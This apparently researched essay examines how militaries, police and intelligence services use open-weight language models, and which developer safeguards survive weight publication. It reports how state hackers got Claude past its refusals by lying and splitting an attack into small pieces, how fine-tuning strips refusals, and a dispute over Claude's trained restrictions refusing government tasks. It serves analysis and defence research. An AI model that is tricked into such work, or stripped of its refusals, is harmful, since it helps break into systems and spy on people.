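Chinese institutions make large claims for their DeepSeek systems, and some are not credible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced in May 2025 that their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At about 208 scenarios a second, a language model would have hardly any time to write about each one, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment. The estimate for human planners is also odd, because it allows them about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time for any staff to plan a battle.

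Cheung and Lau cite Chinese sources on running DeepSeek on drones. One study considers the model small enough, while experts at a PLA artillery academy think R1 is too big and recommend the "more compact" V3. But R1 and V3 are the same size, 671 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, either needs about 335 GB of memory, far more than a small drone could carry. DeepSeek has also published much smaller models that would fit, but they are less capable, and results for R1 don't apply to them.

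Some of the PLA researchers whom Cheung and Lau cite found that V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes that ran evaluations reported that delays varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a poor network, and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Other researchers worry that outsiders could manipulate open-source components or that data could leak.

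There are a few reports of actual use. A senior figure at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He probably had little reason to invent this, but "using" could mean anything from aerodynamic calculations to drafting emails. A Chinese defence contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with an open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek, and Haver judges on that basis that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence. The contractor had a commercial interest in making that claim.

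### Police and surveillance

Chinese police have gone further than the Yueqing study. Cheung and Lau describe officers piloting DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise colleagues on the street. They also describe its integration into video surveillance that analyses faces, vehicles and crowds. Most of these applications are still pilots, and the police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. Cheung and Lau support the claim about drafting with a 2024 book that predates DeepSeek's rise, so it probably rests on their own judgement. Drafting can still matter in a police state, because officers who spend less time on paperwork have more time to watch people.

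In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging code for a social media monitoring program that appeared to run on a version of Llama. Promotional text for the program claimed that it sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI noticed the program only because the developers used ChatGPT to debug the code, and would not have seen it if they had used a downloaded model for that as well.

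### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

According to IANS, the House committees' annex on Zhipu reports that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

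Such a unit would have reason to visit Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST, the US standards institute, identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released up to that point. But the visitors could have come to buy software, complain about it or recruit staff. A working channel between the unit and Zhipu would be evidence that the PLA can get the company's models on request, perhaps with custom changes.

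### Russia, Iran and states with less paperwork

The clearest use in a live operation is an attack on Ukrainian officials that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported in July 2025. A malicious program called a Qwen model over the internet to turn written instructions into commands, then ran those commands to collect information and documents from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

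The Russian hackers did not need their own chips, because the model ran on Hugging Face's servers. That made the operation easier to interrupt than one using a downloaded copy, since Hugging Face could block the requests. It is less clear what the model added, because competent hackers can write such commands themselves and put them in the program beforehand. Security software may find it harder to recognise commands that a model writes afresh, but the attack may also have been an experiment. The attack shows that the hackers had access to Qwen and used it against a real target, but not whether they stole anything they would otherwise have missed.

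The evidence from the 2026 Iran war is much weaker. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that two Hangzhou companies, MizarVision and Jing'an Technology, advertised that they could track American forces with AI and public data. MizarVision combined satellite images with the signals that aircraft and ships broadcast, and published the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It holds a certificate that suppliers to the PLA need, but doesn't disclose its customers. Jing'an released what it called a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, and later deleted it. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications.

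The article names no open-weight model. The companies may not have needed a language model, because image-recognition software can count aircraft in satellite images and existed long before Llama. The article also does not report that Iran used the companies' products. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the House Select Committee on China, cites the article for the claim that Iran attacked American forces with weapons "powered by Chinese AI technology", but the article does not make that claim.

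Far fewer public documents cover Iran, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies than China, whose army advertises to private suppliers and whose military researchers publish in journals. OpenAI and Microsoft have named Iranian and North Korean hackers among the users of hosted models, but no company logs what those hackers run on their own machines. Researchers at a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen in 2025. This shows that the United Arab Emirates has the access and skill to use open-weight models, but not that its police or intelligence services do so. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that these states aren't using such models.

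### How far the evidence goes

The evidence for access is strong. Chinese military institutes have adapted open-weight models, and PLA units have asked for them by name. But the sources are less independent than their number suggests. Cheung wrote or co-wrote both of the Jamestown Foundation's articles, gave Reuters an early look at the second, and was Reuters' expert on ChatBIT. Several of the other studies rely on the same kind of PLA purchasing notice. They would all omit whatever the PLA buys in secret, and might all treat an ambitious notice as evidence of a working system.

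There is almost no evidence of operational effect. The best figure, AVIC's 25 to 31%, comes from a simulation with a score that the researchers chose. No public source measures how much faster a PLA intelligence office works with DeepSeek, or whether its reports became more accurate. The effect could be large, since intelligence services need a lot of translation and summarising, which language models do well. It could also be negative if analysts trust a model that invents facts.

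The Chinese cases give the clearest evidence of what these users would have done without the published model. In December 2024 the military information centre behind ChatBIT applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, was among the inventors. The application lists Llama and the international BLOOM as possible base models, along with the Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. By then, losing Llama would have made little difference to this team. None of these cases shows whether the Chinese models would have been as good if their developers had not had Llama to learn from.

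Hosted models were also a partial substitute for open-weight ones. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline in July 2026, found that military-linked researchers often distilled American models. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they still needed a model that could run entirely within military networks. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries.

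Private companies, rather than state-owned ones, won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a firm in Shanxi province. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, such a company can build a military product without asking DeepSeek, and the PLA can choose among many suppliers. This probably makes adoption faster and cheaper, even where the PLA could have obtained weights privately from a Chinese developer. Open weights also mean that a PLA tender for a DeepSeek tool does not by itself show that DeepSeek cooperates with the military. The US State Department alleges that DeepSeek does so willingly, but that claim needs separate evidence.

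These projects have relied less on American models since 2024, when Llama was the usual base for the known ones. In the later notices the PLA asks for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, so a decision by Meta to withhold its next model would hardly affect them. But a model with a Chinese name can still be based on an American one. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted to run on sixteen Nvidia chips in May 2025 was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1.

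## What weaker accountability means

Police in Norway can download the same open-weight models as police in China. If it matters which of them does, it is because people outside the Norwegian police can find out what officers do with a model and make them stop. Much of the dispute over open weights depends on this difference in accountability.

### Who could stop the monitoring of a protest

Suppose a city's police want to know who attended a march. Facial-recognition software matches the faces in their camera footage to identity-card photographs. A downloaded language model then reads each marcher's online posts and writes a short file on that person. All this can run on the police's own machines, so at first nobody else knows.

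Journalists and campaign groups are the most likely to find out. A reporter may notice an odd purchase of servers, or an officer may leak a file. Journalists and campaigners can't give the police orders, but they can alert the people who can. A rights group can also find a marcher who is willing to sue, and it can pay her lawyers.

A court can require warrants, order the police to delete their files on protesters, or free someone they arrested because of a file. But it can act only when someone brings a case, and a protester who doesn't know about her file can't sue. Suspecting that it exists may not be enough either. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to a law on foreign-intelligence surveillance, because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to.

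A legislature can summon the police chief, read secret documents, cut the budget or ban the practice, though members of the governing party may prefer not to embarrass their own ministers. Voters can remove the minister who approved the files, but the election may be three years away and decided by other issues, such as petrol prices, and a majority may support police surveillance of an unpopular minority. The prospect of an election probably does more good than the vote itself, because a minister who fears a scandal may never approve the files.

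These channels depend on each other. If there is an even chance that journalists expose the files, and an even chance that a court then ends the practice, the chance that the police have to stop is one in four. If the government jails the journalists, that chance falls to almost nothing, even though the judges are as independent as before. Counting institutions on paper is therefore misleading. China has courts, a national legislature and a constitution that promises free speech, but the Communist Party controls the bodies that would have to enforce that promise.

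Officers and clerks can also refuse orders or leak information, so software that replaces fifty clerks removes fifty people who might have done so. A company that hosts the model can cut the police off, even in a country whose courts are useless, but it can't do this once the police have downloaded the weights and run the model themselves. Norway would still have other checks, while in a dictatorship a foreign supplier may have been the only outsider able to object. Published weights therefore weaken accountability most in countries that already have the least, if the police there would otherwise have depended on a foreign supplier. This condition doesn't hold in China, where the police can buy from Chinese companies.

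### Whether a Chinese company can refuse

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, two other articles let officers act on this duty. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" from organisations and citizens. Article 16 lets officers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect files. Officers must stay within their authority, but a company would need an independent court to enforce that limit.

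The law's wording is also vague. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". Secrecy rules add to the uncertainty. *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI), describes a newer category, work secrets, which covers information that is not a state secret but might have "harmful effects" if leaked. An engineer who wanted to warn the press about a request from the security services could hardly tell in advance whether doing so was a crime.

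The law matters most for what AI companies haven't published. An intelligence agency can download open weights without any legal power, but it might need one to get a stronger unreleased model, help with fine-tuning, or the conversations of foreigners who use a company's hosted service.

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army still advertises for new suppliers, which it wouldn't need to do if it could already command every company. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, therefore seems to overstate the case when it says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". A Chinese company can probably decline to bid for a contract, but it would find it harder to refuse a direct request from the security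 services.

The usual evidence for this is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. He criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later the authorities halted his payments company's share sale, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) write in *AI-tocracy* that the authorities detained him for months after he angered the Party, but the public record is less definite. The case is indirect because Ma had given a speech, not refused to help a security agency. Even so, an executive who saw what happened to China's most famous entrepreneur after a speech would think hard before refusing the authorities anything. There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese AI company turning down a security agency, though both sides would have reason to keep one secret.

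Democracies compel companies too. In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to hand over foreign targets' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and fought the order in a secret court, where the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in 2008 and complied, and the public learned most of the details only in 2014. An American company may therefore have to obey in secret, but it can at least argue its case before a judge whom the government can't dismiss, without its executives disappearing as a result.

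### Measuring surveillance

The most detailed measurements of how police use AI where accountability is weak concern facial recognition in China. For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues linked three sets of records. The first covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports placed in Chinese localities between 2014 and 2020. The second covered about three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. The third listed the software registered by 7,837 such companies.

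Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so the economists repeated the estimate using only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather and from protests elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder, for example, can keep people off the streets but has no obvious effect on police software budgets. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

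Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The study therefore compared how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with more and less police AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

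The evidence that AI suppresses protest is suggestive rather than strong. In the simplest test, the reduction of a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, though it meets the usual 5% standard once the analysis accounts for population. A rough comparison of the margins of error also can't rule out that police AI and other AI had the same effect. The economists don't think that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

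They also found that a year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. That fits the worry that AI could replace officers who might refuse orders or leak information. Two years after a first contract that followed unrest, an AI company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting.

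*AI-tocracy* doesn't compare China with any democracies, so it can't show that weak accountability caused any of this. Police in a democracy might also buy facial recognition after a riot. A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), does make the comparison, with data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

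| Average among the 100 largest economies | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Deals to import surveillance AI | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Of these, from China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Of these, from the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought about twice as much, but they are richer and import more advanced technology in general. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. By that measure, weak democracies and autocracies favour surveillance AI by about three percentage points. China's exports lean towards those governments by 22 points, while American exports show no clear lean. Unlike mature democracies, weak democracies and autocracies also buy more from China in years of unrest.

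That difference in timing is the best evidence here that the type of government affects what governments use the technology for. It is weaker evidence that AI damages institutions, because although elections became less fair in the same periods as the imports, a ruler dismantling elections would probably want the cameras anyway.

Having AI surveillance technology is, on its own, weak evidence of how a government uses it. In his 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The index records whether a country has such systems but does not separate lawful from unlawful use. Beraja and colleagues built their export data starting from its bibliography, so the two sources overlap.

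All three datasets end by 2021 and cover cameras far more than language models. A model that reads everyone's posts could be more useful to the police than one that recognises faces, but these studies don't measure how much more.

### Hard cases for the idea

Poland shows how an elected government can weaken some channels of accountability while others survive. Between 2015 and 2023 the ruling party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its allies and took control of judicial appointments. The state also bought Pegasus, Israeli spyware that takes over a phone. Polish agencies used it against 578 people from 2017 to 2022, according to the next government's justice minister. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. In 2021, researchers at the University of Toronto exposed the hacking of his phone. Voters removed the government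 in 2023, and the new parliament opened an inquiry.

Elections still worked when the courts didn't, and they later led to the agencies' exposure. But the agencies had spied on an election campaign, which damages elections too. If better tools had helped the ruling party win in 2023, there would probably have been no inquiry. A yearly democracy score would have shown the decline only gradually.

Secret programmes are hard to hold accountable even in countries with strong courts. From 2001 the US National Security Agency collected bulk records of whom Americans telephoned and when, with a secret court's approval from 2006. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked proof that it did. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress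 had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it. American institutions stopped the collection, but only after about fourteen years and a leak for which the government charged Snowden with espionage. An agency that runs a downloaded model on a classified network needs fewer analysts, so fewer people are in a position to leak.

People abroad have even less recourse. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military said at first that it had hit an Islamic State bomber. After New York Times reporters showed that the driver worked for an aid group, the Pentagon admitted the mistake but later decided to punish nobody. Even with the mistake exposed, the relatives of the dead had no vote in the United States and little prospect of success in its courts. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington had dismissed a suit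 by the families of two Yemenis allegedly killed by an American drone, holding that judges could not review such a strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown called congressional oversight "a joke", though she agreed with the result.

It therefore makes more sense to assess accountability for each use of AI than for a whole country. American police who use facial recognition on American protesters face scrutiny from newspapers, judges and voters. An American unit that uses the same software to choose targets in Yemen faces scrutiny mainly from its own lawyers and perhaps a congressional committee. Anyone who argues that democracies should lead in AI because they abuse power less has to specify which people are protected from that abuse.

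### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer may try to impose a limit that the other channels don't. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, under a contract that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted Anthropic to relax those terms, but months of negotiation failed. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned the company across the government.

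Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

The department also had a more practical argument, which the D.C. Circuit set out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. A commander in that position can't be sure the software will work when it is needed. The department's side also has a democratic argument, since Anthropic is unelected, while voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the military's budget.

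On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against Anthropic and found that it had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that she saw no credible threat behind the designation, only retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations. Her ruling struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

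The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. In his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for the company's opinions on regulating AI. He also rejected the complaint that Anthropic had received no fair hearing, because the Act allows an agency to act first and give notice later when the need is urgent.

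The two courts applied different laws, but they also interpreted the dispute differently. Lin saw a government punishing a critic, while Katsas saw a customer rejecting a supplier's terms. Few people would have objected if the Pentagon had simply bought its AI elsewhere, but the Act also lets an agency keep a supplier out of other companies' work for that agency. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on or disrupt its use. This definition fits a hidden backdoor much better than a restriction the supplier wrote into the contract, although "otherwise manipulate" is broad enough to give the government an argument.

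On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision, so the September ruling stood.

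Anthropic has been able to do things that a Chinese developer probably could not. It publicly refused its own country's military, sued, and won in one of two courts. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs supporting it. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other developers will have noticed that loss.

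The refusal restricted only the use of Claude. The Pentagon can still build autonomous weapons with a supplier that accepts its terms, and only a law could bind every supplier at once. The Pentagon could also strip the restrictions from an open-weight model without negotiating with the developer. Had it done so, the public would have learned much less about the terms on which its military wants to use AI.

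## What makes a developer responsible, and what survives publication

The case for democratic leadership in AI depends on developers being both responsible and based in democracies. A developer can meet either condition without the other, and much of its responsible conduct stops having any effect once its weights are public. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up the bargaining position that Anthropic had with the Pentagon, whether it works in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

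### Conduct and location

A responsible developer, in the usual sense, tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, protects unreleased weights from theft, limits who may use the model and for what, and publishes its test results. Whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship doesn't determine whether its companies do these things.

Several developers in autocracies have at least promised to develop AI responsibly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and the Emirati company G42 signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with thresholds for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. DeepSeek included safety tests in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, although by then the weights had been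 public for eight months.

Meta and Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, but a signature is weak evidence of how a developer will behave, whether the developer is Western or Chinese. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework had never promised one. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating user inputs, which included no tests for dangerous abilities.

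CNAS thinks a developer's location matters more. It describes the most significant risks of Chinese AI as "products of the political system" behind it, and complains that Western researchers scrutinise American developers but not Chinese ones. This is partly right, because safety frameworks mostly address misuse by novices and terrorists rather than by governments. Zhipu could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still give the PLA's Cyberspace Force whatever it asks for, whereas an American developer can at least refuse and go to court. But a developer can only withhold what it still controls. If Zhipu and OpenAI have both published a model, an Iranian ministry can download either one, and neither company can prevent it.

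### After the weights are public

| What the developer does | While it hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Can retest and fix the model at any time | Can warn people, but can't fix their copies |
| Trains the model to refuse | Refusals hold unless a user tricks the model | Users can remove refusals by fine-tuning |
| Filters requests and answers | Runs the filters on its own computers | Users can leave the filters out |
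| Guards the weights | Keeps the model from thieves | Has only its unreleased models left to guard |
| Limits who may use the model | Can close accounts | Can only sue |
| Watches for misuse | Sees the requests | Sees nothing |
| Leaves dangerous knowledge out | Protects against users who trick the model | Still helps, if the subject is narrow |

In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, because it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. People download that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and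 colleagues, 2026).

A cautious developer can keep control of a model for longer by hosting it first and publishing the weights later. That gives the developer some months to see how people misuse the model and improve the safeguards, or to decide against publishing.

### Licences

Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, warfare and espionage, but the builders of ChatBIT ignored them. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* says that Meta has little control over copies on servers in other countries. A licence is a contract, so Meta would have had to sue to enforce it. Only Chinese courts have power over the Academy of Military Science, and they seem very unlikely to order the PLA to delete a chatbot because an American company objects.

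On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use for American agencies that work on defence and national security, and for their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to more allies. Until then, the ban had restrained American contractors, which had lawyers and risked losses in American courts, but it had not restrained the PLA.

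Licences may still work against companies. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can show from the weights alone whether one model was derived from another, which would help Meta catch a firm that secretly sells a modified Llama. But an investigator has to get hold of the suspect model first, and an army that runs its copy on a closed network won't provide it.

### Watching a state at work

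Hosting gives a developer much more power than a licence does. In mid-September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers lied about who they were and gave it the attack in small, harmless-looking pieces. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Over the following ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities.

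Hosting the model therefore let Anthropic detect the campaign but not prevent it, and for a few victims the detection came too late. With a downloaded model, there would have been no accounts to watch or close. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its monitoring look effective, though it also embarrassed itself by disclosing that spies had used its product to steal from a government agency. The hackers could have downloaded a Chinese model, but they risked exposure to use an American hosted one, presumably because it was better at the job.

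Anthropic has since found more state users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven categories of operations, including surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). One of them, a consultant to Mali's security services, had Claude build software for gathering data from mobile operators. Closing the consultant's account may not have protected those operators' customers, because a program written by Claude can usually run without it.

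Refusals have a similar weakness, because a user refused by a hosted model can try a downloaded one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI learned a good deal about a large Chinese effort to suppress dissent. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that such users don't always depend on one model, and gives a Chinese influence operator as its example.

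### Testing the version an attacker would build

Developers often test an open-weight model before release by asking it dangerous questions and counting the refusals, but this is a poor test when users can remove the refusals. OpenAI therefore attacked its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing it, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Many mid-sized governments would fit that description.

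The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, through exercises.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached its "High" threshold in either field. OpenAI published the weights. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological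 threats.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. That error is on the side of caution. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise a more serious objection in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which is that OpenAI judged its own release by its own standard with no outside oversight. They also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since.

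None of this testing restrains a government that has the weights. It does let the developer estimate before release roughly what the model would add to those already available, which is the comparison needed to assess the transfer claim. But OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology and hacking, not on how well it reads intercepted messages.

### Leaving knowledge out

A safeguard that survives publication has to be in the model's weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights. One approach is to simulate this attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover a forbidden ability, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported the first such method to withstand rigorous attacks in the paper's own tests. Later testers found that the method did not hold up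 well against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

Inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that these withstand thousands of examples, but when other people test them, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. In each step, the attacker adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of text. Even a few thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *TamperBench* (2026), which describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", tries to make the claims comparable by running nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models.

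Another approach is never to teach the model the dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched the training texts for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter version deleted every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

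The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the stricter of two tests of threat-related biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times what the best earlier defences had withstood. Some of those earlier defences failed even after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, so a police force that adapted a model protected by one of them to its case files might remove the safeguards by accident.

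However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer. No defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied texts. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still had about as much biology knowledge as a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than deleting every suspicious document, which may explain why it had less effect.

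Filtering also produces only one model, so vaccine researchers lose the filtered knowledge along with everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, tests a possible way around this by adding a small removable module to the model for each dangerous subject. The virology module learns from every virology paper in the training data, while the shared weights learn from only some of them, about half in the main experiment. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can keep the module for trusted laboratories and delete it from the published copy. With four modules, one training run can produce sixteen versions of the model.

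In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. It worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training texts by subject, as might happen in practice. In that case, the model without its modules predicted texts on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. The separation was also clearer in larger models.

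The largest model had 5 billion weights, though, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. The researchers' attack was also weak. It used about half a million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, about 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

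### Why this works for viruses and not for spying

Facts about dangerous viruses come from a small share of texts, and a model without them is still useful to nearly everyone. But a model that writes files on protesters needs to read posts, recognise names and summarise. Models learn those skills from ordinary text of every kind, and people download language models to use them, so a developer that removed them would have no product left. The same is true of translation and of planning the movement of supplies, which is much the same work for an army as for a supermarket.

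Supplying the model with texts defeated the filter in the biology tests, and intelligence work normally involves supplying texts too. An analyst gives the model intercepted messages and asks what is in them, which works even if the messages weren't in its training data.

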